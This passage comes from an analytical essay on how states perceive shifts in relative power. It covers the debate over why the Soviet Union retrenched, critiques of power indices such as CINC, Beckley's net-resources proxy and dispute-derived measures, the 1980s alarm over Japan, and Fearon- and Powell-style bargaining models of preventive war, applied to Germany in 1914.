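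Secrecy persisted after reform began. In December 1988 the Politburo discussed publishing the real burden of defence spending, and Mikhail Gorbachev, general secretary since March 1985, refused. He had just announced a cut of half a million troops, and he feared that the cut would look absurdly small if people knew the cost of defence. The following May he gave a figure of 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the previously published figure, but Western analysts thought it was still too low. Soviet leaders also disagreed among themselves about the burden. Gorbachev put it at 20% of output, while Oleg Baklanov, who oversaw the defence industry for the party, claimed it was less than 12% and later conceded that it might have been 15%.

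### The case for material decline

Brooks and Wohlforth argued against a large literature that attributed the end of the Cold War to new ideas. They thought the Soviet Union's material position had worsened so much by the mid-1980s that any leader would most likely have chosen some form of retrenchment, meaning cuts to foreign and military commitments.

Some scholars date the Soviet downturn to the mid-1970s. Growth halved between 1975 and 1980, and returns on investment and the rate of innovation fell. The number of foreign patents granted to Soviet scientists dropped by almost 11% between 1981 and 1985, although research was taking a growing share of national income. The share of draft-age men who tried to avoid the army rose from 27% in 1964–73 to 38% in 1974–78. These scholars argue that a single bad year proves little, but each further year of stagnation makes it harder to call the problem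 temporary.

They compare the Soviet Union with Britain before 1914, whose economy by their figure grew on average 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than Germany's between 1893 and 1913. (The totals they quote, 56% and 90% over the twenty years, imply a gap of about one point, the same as the Soviet one.) The Soviet gap was therefore not unusual, and their argument depends on why it hurt Moscow more. Britain had several rivals, who would use part of any new strength against one another, whereas any relative power the Soviet Union lost went to a single opponent and its allies. Britain was also declining from first place, while the Soviet Union had never come near American output, so when it stopped gaining it lost its prospect of catching up as well as some of its relative power.

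The Soviet Union's international position was also becoming more expensive to maintain. Moscow sold its East European allies oil and raw materials in return for goods that would have been hard to sell elsewhere, and after the Polish crisis of 1980–81 it lent them large sums too. Western firms were sharing the expense of new technology through alliances and spreading production across countries. Since they did this most in electronics, computers and aerospace, Soviet isolation from world markets was becoming a military handicap. General Makhmut Gareev, a deputy chief of the general staff, recalled proposing a crash programme in microelectronics on the scale of the nuclear effort of the 1950s. But the Soviet economy had been growing at its fastest in the 1950s, and by the 1980s, according to Gorbachev's figures, the military already received 20 of the 25 billion roubles spent on science.

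The article's most persuasive evidence comes from the "old thinkers", the conservatives in the army, the KGB and the party. Many of them acknowledged Soviet decline, which counts against the claim that only people with new ideas could see it. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, who joined the coup against Gorbachev, said that the country "simply lacked the power" to oppose all the NATO states. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who killed himself when the coup failed, had written that by the mid-1980s everyone who knew the real state of the economy understood that foreign policy had to change. Both men had reason to blame Gorbachev for throwing away a strong position, so their admissions carry some weight.

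### The case for new ideas and new leaders

English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, accepts that Soviet decline was necessary for reform but argues that it was not enough. He thinks most of the old leadership had stopped caring much about the country's relative position by the late 1960s. He describes these leaders as corrupt, often ignorant of economic trends and content to muddle through. In his view, someone had to decide that the decline mattered, and the people who did so had not formed their views in response to it.

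Many of the Soviet reformers had formed their views long before the slump. Dufaud (2021), in *A History of the Thirteen in the USSR*, reviews a study by Sophie Momzikoff-Markoff that traces the new foreign policy to a generation of reformers who came of age intellectually in the 1950s, when the economy was booming, so the later fall in growth to 2% cannot be what made them reformers. Their "new thinking" held that nuclear weapons and other global problems gave states a common interest in security, and that no state could gain security at another's expense. A leader who believed this would no longer judge the country's safety by whether it matched every American weapon. *The "New Political Thinking" and Soviet Foreign Policy* (2011) quotes a Soviet self-criticism that the country had missed other chances for security in its "bid for military-strategic parity".

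English also disputes the evidence about the old thinkers. He argues that Yazov owed his post to Gorbachev and may have gone along for the sake of his career, and that others delayed arms control where they could. In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (2002), Brooks and Wohlforth answer that hindering particular concessions does not amount to having an alternative policy. The only alternative English offers comes from Gareev, who wanted to leave Third World clients to themselves, stay out of Afghanistan and stop matching the American arsenal weapon for weapon. In the same interview, Gareev favoured a smaller army and fewer troops in Eastern Europe. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that this was itself a plan for retrenchment, and would have been a drastic one under Brezhnev.

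Both sides rely on memoirs, which is a weakness because former Soviet officials wrote them after the collapse, when economic necessity was a convenient excuse for whatever they had agreed to. America's *Rethinking New Thinking*, a review of English's earlier book, criticises him for relying on memoirs too much and hardly documenting how particular thinkers influenced particular decisions. Politburo notes from the time are better evidence. In October 1986 Gorbachev told his colleagues that they would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". But he was trying to persuade sceptics, and English and his critics agree that economic necessity was the argument most likely to win them over.

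Status also helps explain the form that the policy took. Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko argue in *Shortcut to Greatness* (2003) that neither decline nor the spread of ideas explains why Gorbachev preferred radical new thinking to more conventional reform. New thinking could raise the country's standing even as it made concessions. Gorbachev could seek greatness by introducing a new kind of world politics, where Khrushchev had sought it through missiles. Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, insists that any explanation must make the nuclear revolution central. Brooks and Wohlforth give it a smaller role. Nuclear weapons had not changed in the 1980s, so they could not have prompted the retreat, but they made it safer, since no one was going to invade a country that had thousands of them.

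### Testing both on timing

| Years | The economy | What leaders believed | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–79 | Growth falls by half | Confidence in military parity | Slower growth in military spending, but intervention in Africa and then Afghanistan |
| 1980–84 | Growth behind America's | Worry about relative decline in Politburo meetings | No invasion of Poland; limits on military spending |
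| 1985–87 | A good harvest in 1986, then slow growth | Gorbachev expects faster growth to pay for reform | Higher military spending planned; escalation in Afghanistan; a missile treaty with large concessions |
| 1988–89 | Budget deficit of 9% to 11% of output | Faster growth has not come | Withdrawal from Afghanistan; cut of 500,000 troops; no force in Eastern Europe |

Soviet leaders expressed worry about the slowdown roughly five years after it began. That is not a long delay, since good and bad harvests made the trend harder to see. It corresponds to an updating weight of about one sixth, higher than the 0.1 that Tessman and colleagues assumed for news of a country's own losses. The comparison is rough because anxious remarks in a meeting are not a numerical estimate, but it does not suggest that Soviet leaders were unusually slow to notice the slowdown.

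These dates count against English on one point, because the Politburo was already discussing decline under Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, the three leaders before Gorbachev, none of whom was considered a new thinker. It also acted on this concern to a limited extent. Andropov, then head of the KGB, remarked in 1980 that "the quota for our interventions abroad has been exhausted", and the leadership ruled out sending troops to Poland. New leaders were therefore needed only for the public admission of decline, which came under Gorbachev, and not for the private one.

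A second delay, of five to eight years, separates the worry from the radical change of policy, and the material argument explains this delay less well. Brooks and Wohlforth say that leaders naturally try familiar remedies first, and Gorbachev's early policy fits that claim. He began with "acceleration", a drive for faster growth through heavy investment and the methods of the defence industry, and he reversed his predecessors' limits on military spending. If his ideas alone had determined policy, the retreat should have begun in 1985. English replies that Gorbachev had intended to retreat all along and was waiting until he could carry it through, but the early spending is hard to reconcile with that.

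The missile treaty of December 1987 fits the material account less well, because Moscow agreed to destroy far more missiles than Washington did, and it agreed before the worst of the economic crisis. Yet Akhromeev, one of the soldiers most attached to the old order, gave an economic reason for the treaty. He told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that his country was in trouble and that this was why it had made "such a lopsided deal". He wanted Shultz's goodwill, however, which may have shaped what he said.

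By the crisis of 1988, Soviet internal debt had risen to 36% of output, from 20% in 1986, and the deficit had risen from 2.4% to 8.8%. Brooks and Wohlforth treat this as mounting material pressure, but they also say that Gorbachev's policy of acceleration did much to produce it. A more cautious leader might have kept the slow stagnation of 1984 going for years. The pressure that finally forced a choice was therefore partly Gorbachev's doing, so it was not a cause wholly independent of who was in power and what he believed.

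The timing also cannot settle how much weight each cause deserves. Brooks and Wohlforth concede that scholars have no standard for how long a delay must be before it counts against a material explanation, so theirs fits a change in 1988 as well as it would have fit one in 1982. Their claim is strongest in the modest form they gave it in 2002, that retrenchment was the most likely response to decline but not the only possible one. This explains why no strong group in Moscow proposed to carry on as before, but it explains much less well why Gorbachev let the East European governments fall in 1989, which he had not planned. By Brooks and Wohlforth's own account, he would have been happy to keep those governments if their citizens had not risen against them. The decision not to shoot depended much more on Gorbachev himself than the decision to spend less did.

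## Whether the leaders or the indices were wrong

Anyone who says that leaders noticed a shift in power five or twenty years late has to know when the shift happened. Soviet leaders seem to have taken about five years to voice their worry, but that figure would change if the slowdown began earlier or later than usually estimated. If an index is wrong about the balance of power, leaders who judged the balance correctly will appear to have misjudged it.

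### Russia's share and the concentration index

In a footnote to *The Perception of Power*, Wohlforth showed how much can depend on one doubtful figure. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey, the creators of CINC, had also devised a concentration index, which expresses how unequally the great powers divide their combined capabilities. It is 0 if all have equal shares and 1 if one power has everything. For *N* powers,

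concentration = √[(sum of the squared shares − 1/*N*) ÷ (1 − 1/*N*)].

On the eve of the First World War, the index was 0.208, close to its lowest value. Wohlforth lowered Russia's share from 18% to 10%, because contemporaries had a low opinion of Russian power, and gave the other eight percentage points to Germany. This raised the index to 0.244, above the median and near the mean of 0.250.

This weakens Singer and his colleagues' finding that equality of power was associated with war in the twentieth century. They measured war by adding up the months each nation spent fighting, so a few huge wars dominate the result. In their data, the two world wars and the Korean War all came at times when power was less concentrated than usual. With Wohlforth's figures, the First World War came at a time of roughly average concentration. He adds that the finding would disappear if the data for the Second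 World War were similarly wrong.

Wohlforth's result depends heavily on which powers receive the eight percentage points he takes from Russia. With eight great powers, the formula implies he raised Germany from about 19% to about 27%. Had he divided the points among the other seven powers in proportion to their size, the index would have risen only to about 0.219. He admits that any such percentages are somewhat arbitrary, though he thinks the documents clearly imply a weaker Russia and a stronger Germany.

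He also changed only one observation, replacing measured with perceived power for 1914. Consistency requires doing the same for every other year, including the peaceful ones, and no one knows what pattern would remain. A low opinion of Russia also does not prove that Russia was weak. The first weeks of the war gave mixed evidence, since the Germans destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg while other Russian armies were beating Austria-Hungary in Galicia.

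### Net resources

The American political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that most indices exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries because they count gross resources. A country has to feed, police and protect its people before it can use anything against a rival, and a large, poor population consumes most of what it produces. Beckley would subtract the resources used in these ways, but no one has complete records of them for two centuries, so he uses gross domestic product (GDP) multiplied by GDP per head as a proxy.

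Germany and Russia before the First World War show the difference this makes. The figures are the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates in 1990 dollars, and those for Russia cover the territory of the later Soviet Union.

| 1913 | Germany | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 65 million | 156 million |
| GDP | $237 billion | $232 billion |
| GDP per head | $3,650 | $1,490 |
| GDP × GDP per head (Russia = 1) | 2.5 | 1 |

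Germany and Russia were equal by GDP, but Germany was two and a half times as strong by Beckley's proxy. The proxy therefore supports the German officials' dismissal of the existing Russian army, but not their fear of Russia's future, because on Maddison's figures Germany's advantage had been about the same in 1900. Russia's output had grown slightly faster than Germany's since then, but so had its population. Moltke was worried about railways and the Great Program, which the formula leaves out.

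Beckley tested his measure on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years, and found that net resources predicted the outcomes better than gross ones. When he replaced the measures of power in recent studies from leading journals with his measure, it fitted the data better in most of them.

However, Beckley's proxy is only loosely related to his argument for it. The argument is about subtracting a country's costs from its output, but the proxy multiplies GDP by GDP per head. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a measure that does subtract. Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020) calculate a "surplus domestic product" by deducting from GDP what a population needs for bare subsistence. If subsistence costs $400 a head in Maddison's dollars, Russia in 1913 has $170 billion left and Germany $211 billion. Germany is still ahead, but by about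 a quarter rather than the 150% given by Beckley's proxy. Beckley can reply that subsistence is only one of the costs he has in mind, but he would still need a reason to think that the total matches what his formula implies.

The formula also gives odd results when a state expands. If a state annexes a province that adds 10% to its output and 30% to its population, its score falls by 7%, even if the province pays for its own administration and supplies soldiers.

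### Learning a measure from disputes

Beckley chose his formula and then tested it, whereas Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, derived a measure from the outcomes. They began with the standard measure, the capability ratio, which is one state's CINC score divided by the sum of both states' scores. It was barely better than random guessing at predicting who prevails in a militarised dispute (a threat, display or use of force between states).

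Their own measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, uses the same underlying data in a different way:

1. For each past dispute they take the components of CINC separately for each state, without averaging them.
2. They train several algorithms to predict the outcome from these figures.
3. They combine the algorithms' predictions, relying more on those that do well on disputes left out of their training.
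4. They apply the combined model to other pairs of states, including pairs that never fought, and obtain the probability that each side would win.

Suppose two states have equal CINC scores, but the first has a much larger population and the second produces much more steel. The capability ratio gives each state a 50% chance of winning a dispute between them. If states that produce more steel have usually won such disputes, DOE will give the second state a higher chance.

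Carroll and Kenkel report that DOE predicts outcomes about ten times better than the capability ratio. They also repeated eighteen studies that had used power as a control variable, and found that DOE usually improved the fit, both on the data used to estimate the model and on data held back. In another case, using DOE led them to find, contrary to the original study, that conflict is most likely when the state that gains least from existing arrangements is by far the stronger. But the capability ratio improves very little on guessing, so ten times that improvement may still be modest. Most disputes in the standard data also end without a winner.

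A deeper difficulty is that states choose which disputes to enter. Suppose a strong state has a hundred quarrels with weaker ones. In eighty of them the weaker state gives way at once, so no dispute enters the data. In the other twenty the weaker state resists because it has a strong ally or cares much more about the issue, and it wins half of them. The strong state has got its way in ninety cases, but a researcher who looks only at recorded disputes will find ten wins in twenty and conclude that strength makes no difference.

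*Resolve, Capabilities, and the Outcomes of Interstate Disputes, 1816-1976* (1983) reports a similar result. In a random sample of 164 disputes, capabilities were unrelated to the outcome, while each side's resolve was consistently related to it. Motivation may matter more than resources, or weak states may resist openly only when they are highly motivated. Either way, an index could measure resources accurately and still fail to predict how disputes end, so the capability ratio's poor predictions do not by themselves prove that CINC is a bad measure of resources.

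Researchers derive DOE from past victories, so it also has the circularity that Wohlforth avoided by defining power as resources. Like CINC, it is retrospective.

*The Balance of Power and War* finds that the various measures are strongly correlated and argues that choosing between them is unlikely to change most results. This is compatible with the large difference Carroll and Kenkel found, because many pairs of states are so unequal that any sensible measure ranks them the same way. The measures are more likely to differ on rivals such as Germany and Russia, the pairs that matter for perception lag.

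The textbook also shows that researchers can reach opposite conclusions from a single measure. It uses CINC scores for 1816 to 2014 in two tests. In the first, a state is more likely to start a confrontation the stronger it is relative to the other state in the pair. The second test looks at whether a pair has a confrontation, regardless of who starts it, and finds that unequal pairs have fewer. The author takes these results as support for rival theories and says he does not know why they differ.

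The two results can both be true, because inequality can make a pair of states more peaceful while making the stronger one more likely to attack. Suppose an equal pair has four confrontations in a thousand years and each state starts two. An unequal pair has three, of which the stronger state starts 2.5 on average and the weaker 0.5. In both analyses, though, the predicted effect of the power ratio is negligible, so even a perfect measure of power might explain little about when wars begin.

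### Turning points in the power cycle

The measures discussed so far compare states at one moment. Doran holds that statesmen care at least as much about where a state's share is heading. He calls the long rise and fall of that share the state's power cycle and says every cycle has four kinds of critical point. The share begins to rise at the lower turning point. It rises fastest at the first inflection point and more slowly after that. It peaks at the upper turning point and then falls, and at the second inflection point the fall begins to slow.

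Doran assumes that governments forecast by extending the recent trend in a straight line, since they have no good reason to prefer any of the countless more complicated forecasts. He pictures this line as a tangent to the curve of the state's share of power. The tangent becomes steeper until the first inflection point and flatter after it, so the expected future starts to worsen long before the share falls. He compares the critical points to turning points in the business cycle, which economists have not been able to predict.

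In the three-state example, State B grows at 4% a year, faster than A but slower than the much smaller C. Over six decades, B's share changes by +3.5, +3.1, +2.3, +1.0, −0.8 and −2.7 percentage points. In year 30 its share is 41.2%, and its government projects that the last decade's gain of 2.3 points will continue.

| Forecast made in year 30 | Expected share | Actual share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
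| For year 40 | 43.5% | 42.2% | 1.3 points |
| For year 50 | 45.7% | 41.4% | 4.4 points |
| For year 60 | 48.0% | 38.7% | 9.4 points |

The error grows with the length of the forecast, and Doran remarks that the planners who look furthest ahead are therefore the most mistaken. But the example counts against his claim that straight-line forecasts fail only at the critical points. B's government made its forecast ten years before the peak, and its error grew gradually, without any particular year in which the government had to discover it.

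Doran thinks Germany's share of power peaked in the decade before the First World War, because Russia, the United States and Japan were growing at the edges of the system. On this view, German leaders were right to be pessimistic about the future even though their industry was growing. A historian who compared their statements only with Germany's power at the time would wrongly attribute that pessimism to bias.

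His evidence that critical points lead to war is harder to assess. He counts nine among the major powers in the twenty years after 1885, or almost one every two years, so a war at almost any time in that period would have come soon after one. No war between European great powers broke out in those twenty years. He also dates the peak of Spanish power to about 1580 and connects it with the Armada's attack on England in 1588, but an eight-year gap leaves room for many other causes. Wohlforth's objections to the dates of the German peak and the Russian low point apply here too, because an error of several years could mean that a critical point came after the war it is supposed to have led to.

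### The false alarm over Japan

In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States as the leading economic power. Clyde Prestowitz, who had negotiated with Japan for the Reagan administration, gave his 1988 book *Trading Places* the subtitle "How We Allowed Japan to Take the Lead". In a 1989 Business Week/Harris poll, about two-thirds of respondents considered Japan's economy a greater threat than the Soviet military.

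They could point to plenty of indicators. Japan accounted for more than a third of the American trade deficit in 1987. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in world semiconductor sales the year before. Most of the ten largest banks in the world were Japanese, and for a time the Tokyo stock market was worth more than New York's.

Japan's gain on America in total output looked even more alarming, but nearly all of it came from the rise of the yen. In dollars, Japan's GDP rose from about 32% of America's in 1985 to about 59% in 1988. A straight line through those two points reaches parity in 1993. The yen almost doubled against the dollar over those three years. At the 1985 exchange rate, Japan's GDP in 1988 would have been about 31% of America's.

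Share prices in Tokyo began to collapse at the start of 1990, and Japanese growth fell from about 4% a year in the 1980s to just over 1% in the 1990s. Measured in dollars, Japan's GDP peaked at about 73% of America's in 1995, when the yen was very strong, and fell to about 38% by 2010. Because Japan's growth rate itself fell, this was not the kind of turning point that Doran's second principle describes, in which a state's share peaks although its growth rate stays the same.

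Beckley's proxy would not have prevented the mistake. At market exchange rates, Japan's GDP per head in 1995 was about 50% higher than America's, and multiplying this by GDP would have put Japan about 12% ahead of the United States. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in prices, Japan's score was about a third of America's. The Australian Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) avoids this error by applying the "Beckley formula" to forecasts of GDP at purchasing power parity. The result makes up 0.83% of the institute's index of national power, so it hardly affects a country's overall score.

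The Carnegie Endowment (2026) links current interest in measuring power to the return of great-power competition, in which governments want to know who is winning. It warns that dashboards of weighted proxies give a false impression of clarity, and asks whether what matters is a country's rank, the gap between it and others, or its distance from the frontier. For Japan in 1988, these measures differed widely. It ranked second in output, far behind the United States, but in memory chips and cars it was at the frontier or defining it. An American chip maker and an American general could both have judged Japan correctly and still disagreed about whether the United States was losing its lead.

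Some of the warnings may have proved false partly because people acted on them. In 1987 American semiconductor firms founded Sematech, a research consortium that received about $100 million a year from the federal government, and the American industry later regained its lead. Historians disagree about how much credit Sematech deserves. If it deserves much, the people who raised the alarm were partly right about chips, even though Japan never overtook the American economy.

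### Studying only the countries that declined

Friedberg chose Britain because its relative power was shrinking, and scholars study Soviet perceptions partly because the Soviet Union collapsed. In such cases, any official who said things were going well turns out to be wrong or late, and any official who raised the alarm looks perceptive. Neilson doubts whether Britain belongs among these cases of decline. But even if all of them are real declines, they include no false alarms, so researchers cannot use them to estimate how often leaders see a decline that is not happening.

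Suppose that 100 governments each face a rising rival, and that 20 of them are really in lasting decline.

| | Alarm in the 20 declining countries | Alarm in the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious officials | 10 | 8 |
| Officials quick to see decline | 16 | 32 |

A historian who studies only the 20 declining countries will find that cautious officials missed half the cases and will recommend quicker recognition. In that sample, quicker recognition produces six more correct warnings and has no visible drawback. Across all 100 countries, it also produces 24 more false warnings. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which the historian cannot learn from the 20 cases alone.

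The same bias affects judgements about individuals. Friedberg's "change agents", the officials who pushed for lower estimates of British power, seem far-sighted because later events supported their view. An American official who argued in 1988 that Japan was about to take the lead might have reasoned just as carefully from trade, patents and growth rates, but would look foolish now.

Researchers could reduce the problem by choosing cases according to what officials could see at the time. They might include every great power whose main rival had grown faster for ten years, whatever happened afterwards. Britain facing Germany in 1900 and the United States facing Japan in 1985 would both qualify. So would the United States facing the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, although the missile gap feared in those years turned out not to exist. For each case, they would record who raised the alarm, on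 what evidence, and whether the rival overtook the other state.

Some forecasts would remain impossible to score. Moltke expected Russia to be too strong for Germany by about 1917. Russia was in revolution that year and soon left the war, but the war had done much to cause the revolution, so no one can say whether Russia would have completed its armament on time had it stayed at peace.

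## How a late correction affects the choice between war, bargaining and retreat

Moltke wanted Germany to fight in 1914 because he expected it to be weaker by 1917. A state starts a preventive war to fight on better terms than it expects to have later. Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, distinguishes this from preemption, in which a state expects an imminent attack and wants to strike first. A declining state can also bargain with its rival or give up some of its commitments. Its choice depends partly on when it notices the decline and what it then believes about the future.

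### Why a rising state's promises fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states would do better to agree on whatever division of the spoils they expect from a war than to fight it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why states with sensible leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. They may disagree about who is stronger or more willing to fight, because each side knows things about itself that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Or they may agree about all of this but be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

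The second difficulty is the commitment problem. No court can make a state keep its promises, so a state that is weak now cannot guarantee that it won't demand more once it is strong. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight while its own odds are still good. Levy calls this one of only two or three ways in which rational states can end up at war.

In Fearon's argument, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects its rival to attack. It can do so even if it judges its rival's strength and intentions correctly. Both sides correctly foresee the shift in power, which is part of the reason they fight, so better statistics would not prevent such a war.

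### A case with two periods

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war with probability *p* in the first period and *p* − *d* in the second. The winner takes the whole prize in every remaining period, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by *c* in whichever period it happens. The rising state makes an offer in each period, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war.

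1. If the declining state fights now, it has a chance *p* of winning both prizes, so it expects 2*p* − *c*.
2. If it waits, it could still fight for the second prize and expect *p* − *d* − *c*. The rising state will then offer exactly that much. (This assumes that *c* is no larger than *p* − *d*.)
3. In the first period the rising state can offer at most the whole prize. The best possible peace is therefore worth 1 + *p* − *d* − *c*.
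4. War pays more than any peace if 2*p* − *c* is greater than 1 + *p* − *d* − *c*, which simplifies to *d* > 1 − *p*.

With *p* at 0.7, the threshold is 0.3. The table assumes that *c* is 0.2.

| Expected fall | War now | Best possible peace | Share of the first prize needed to prevent war | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 0.75 | Bargain |
| 0.35 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.05 | War |

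The rising state has to concede *p* + *d* in advance to compensate for what it will take later. When the expected fall is 0.35, this concession would exceed the whole prize.

Both states would have preferred a binding agreement to war. If the declining state could keep 0.65 of the prize in both periods, it would receive 1.30 instead of the 1.20 it expects from war. The rising state would receive 0.70 instead of 0.60 minus its costs of fighting. But in the second period the rising state can prevent war by offering only 0.15, and nothing can make it offer 0.65.

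### How much depends on time and cost

Fearon's own model has infinitely many periods. Each state values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, and the rising state's chance of victory increases once, from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The same four steps then give war if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

For states that care about the future, the right-hand side is tiny. With δ at 0.9 and *c* at 0.2, even the fall of 0.05 leads to war, because the loss is now permanent and the rising state still has only one period's prize to make up for it. The two-period case gives the same result if the worse odds last long enough. If they last for seven periods instead of one, the declining state loses 0.35 in all from a fall of 0.05, which is more than the unchanged threshold of 0.3.

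In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) points out that in a related model of Fearon's, a fixed cost of war becomes negligible beside an endless stream of benefits. He assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction *f* of the prize. For very patient states, war is then certain if *d*(1 − *f*) > *f*. If fighting destroys 10% of the prize, a fall of more than about 0.11 leads to war, and if it destroys 30%, the fall must exceed about 0.43. In the two-period case, *c* drops out only because war costs the same in either period. The figures of 0.05 and 0.35 therefore illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of how large a real shift has to be.

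Powell's general result is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in a single period than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the prize after each side gets as much as it could win by fighting. So the speed of a shift matters as well as its size. Two states may be able to reach a bargain despite a fall of 0.3 in relative power spread over thirty years, but not if the same fall happens in one year. Relative power usually moves by less than half a percentage point a year, so most real shifts should be slow enough to bargain over, provided that both sides keep track of them.

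### War before the correction

If one side does not recognize the shift in power, war can break out before anyone corrects the mistake. Suppose a declining state still believes it would win a war with probability 0.7, while its rival correctly estimates that probability at 0.5. If the prize is worth 1 and war would cost each side 0.05, the declining state will insist on at least 0.65 of the prize and its rival will concede at most 0.55. The two can agree only if their estimates differ by less than the combined cost of fighting.

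Fearon illustrates such a disagreement with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to more than 1. Russia saw no need for real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. Japan was willing to compromise, but could not easily prove how good its army had become. Russia had no reason to believe mere announcements, and if Japan had revealed its war plans, Russia could have countered them more easily.

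Leaders who reasoned consistently would sometimes conclude that a rival who refuses to back down in a crisis is stronger than they had thought. Fearon knows of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their opinion of a rival's willingness to fight. If he is right, bargaining does little to correct mistaken estimates of power, which helps explain why it so often takes a war to correct them.

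### Two effects of noticing late

A late correction can change a state's estimate of its present strength, its forecast, or both. In the two-period case, the condition for war can also be written as *p* + *d* > 1, where *p* is present strength and *d* is the expected fall. A larger expected fall therefore favours war, while a lower estimate of present strength favours bargaining.

| What the declining state believes | *p* | *d* | *p* + *d* | Outcome |
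|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 | Bargain |
| It is as strong as it thought but will soon be much weaker | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.05 | War |
| It is already weaker and will decline a little further | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 | Bargain |

The last two rows end at the same point, with a chance of victory of 0.35, but the government in the last row notices the decline later, after its chance has fallen by 0.2. By then it is weaker and has less power left to lose, so if the end point of a decline is fixed, delay makes preventive war less likely. In this two-period example, a state whose chances are already even or worse will never start a preventive war, because it would have to expect a fall larger than its current chance of victory, which is impossible.

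A late correction favours war when it raises the forecast of further decline by more than it lowers the estimate of present strength. A sudden correction can easily do this, because officials who have just discovered a loss may not know how long it took. In the first example, State A's share of capabilities falls by about nine points in twenty years. If its ministers discover the loss all at once and assume it happened in the last five years, they will project a further loss of 1.8 points a year, when the true rate is under half a point. The same mistake about dates would inflate *d*, even though a share of capabilities is not the same as a chance of victory.

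### Germany in 1914

German leaders were slow to revise their low opinion of the existing Russian army, but they quickly accepted a frightening forecast of its future strength. In the example's terms, *p* stayed high while *d* rose, and both favoured war. Suppose they gave Germany a 0.6 chance of victory in 1914 and a 0.3 chance for two periods from 1917. The total loss from waiting would be 0.6, above the threshold of 0.4. If they had thought Russia had already recovered much of its strength and put their chances in 1914 at 0.45, the loss would have been 0.3, below a threshold of 0.55. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a higher opinion of the Russian army in 1914 could have made German leaders less willing to fight it.

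Fearon thinks the commitment problem was real in this case. German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue its interests in the Balkans more aggressively and so endanger Austria-Hungary from within. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for peace, but he writes that such a promise would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing".

Fearon does not think this preventive logic caused the First World War by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria-Hungary impose its will on Serbia. He thinks it made them much more willing to risk war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further and held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon's more cautious view fits the evidence from July 1914 better, including Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's hope for a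 local war.

How far Germany expected its chances of winning to fall also depended on how it planned to fight. Dong Sun Lee traces how the Schlieffen Plan, the German strategy of rapid manoeuvre, shaped both Germany's motive for preventive war and its opportunities for diplomacy with Russia. If the plan had not depended on beating France first, Russia's new railways would probably have lowered Germany's chances less, and the generals would have had less reason to hurry.

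Most accounts of preventive war focus on the declining state. *Shifting power, preventive logic, and the response of the target* (2016), by Levy and the historian William Mulligan, examines the response of the rising state, which in 1914 was Russia. By the logic of the two-period case, Russia should have made large concessions to stay at peace until 1917. It had made such a concession over Bosnia in 1909, but it refused to make another over Serbia.

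One possible reason is that the concession would itself have weakened Russia. If Serbia had collapsed, Austria-Hungary would have had more troops to spare for the Russian front, and Russia might then have faced further demands. Germany also misread how far Russia would go. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. Jagow had already written that there was bound to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Because Russia would have had reason to give the same warning if it were bluffing, the warning had little effect in Berlin. So even if both sides had agreed about the balance of power, they could still have misjudged each other's willingness to fight.

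### Accommodating a rising state

Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), are more optimistic about shifts that states see coming. A rising state should press for more whenever it expects to gain from it, and a declining state that anticipates the shift should grant these demands as they arise, so grievances don't build up and cause a major war. Kim and Morrow also think it matters little whether the rising state is about to overtake its rival, because they expect a predictable shift to have the same effect on demands whether it takes the rising state to 70%, 100% or 130% of the other's capabilities.

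In their model, a rising state is more willing to fight when it accepts risk more readily, is less satisfied with existing arrangements and expects war to do it less harm. They argue that no state starts a war that it expects to be long and bloody, so shifts in power cause small wars, which occasionally become big ones when other great powers join in. The war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia is one of their examples.

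Kim and Morrow's argument depends on states anticipating the shift in power. Suppose a rising state's growing strength entitles it, by the logic of bargaining, to an additional 1 percent of the prize each year. A rival that notices can concede that much every year for twenty years, and no single concession is worth a war. A rival that doesn't notice will refuse each demand and eventually face a claim for 20 percent. By Powell's reasoning, gradual concession is safer, even though both paths lead to the same division. Kim and Morrow's account is therefore weakest when states take longest to notice the shift.

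Concessions also differ in how much power they transfer. Britain lost little when it stopped using St Lucia as a major naval base. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have considered necessary to defend Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns refused partly because they feared he might use the islands to press them for more, and the refusal led to the Winter War. A state that corrects its estimate early can begin by giving up places like St Lucia, but one that corrects it late may have only strategic territory left to offer.

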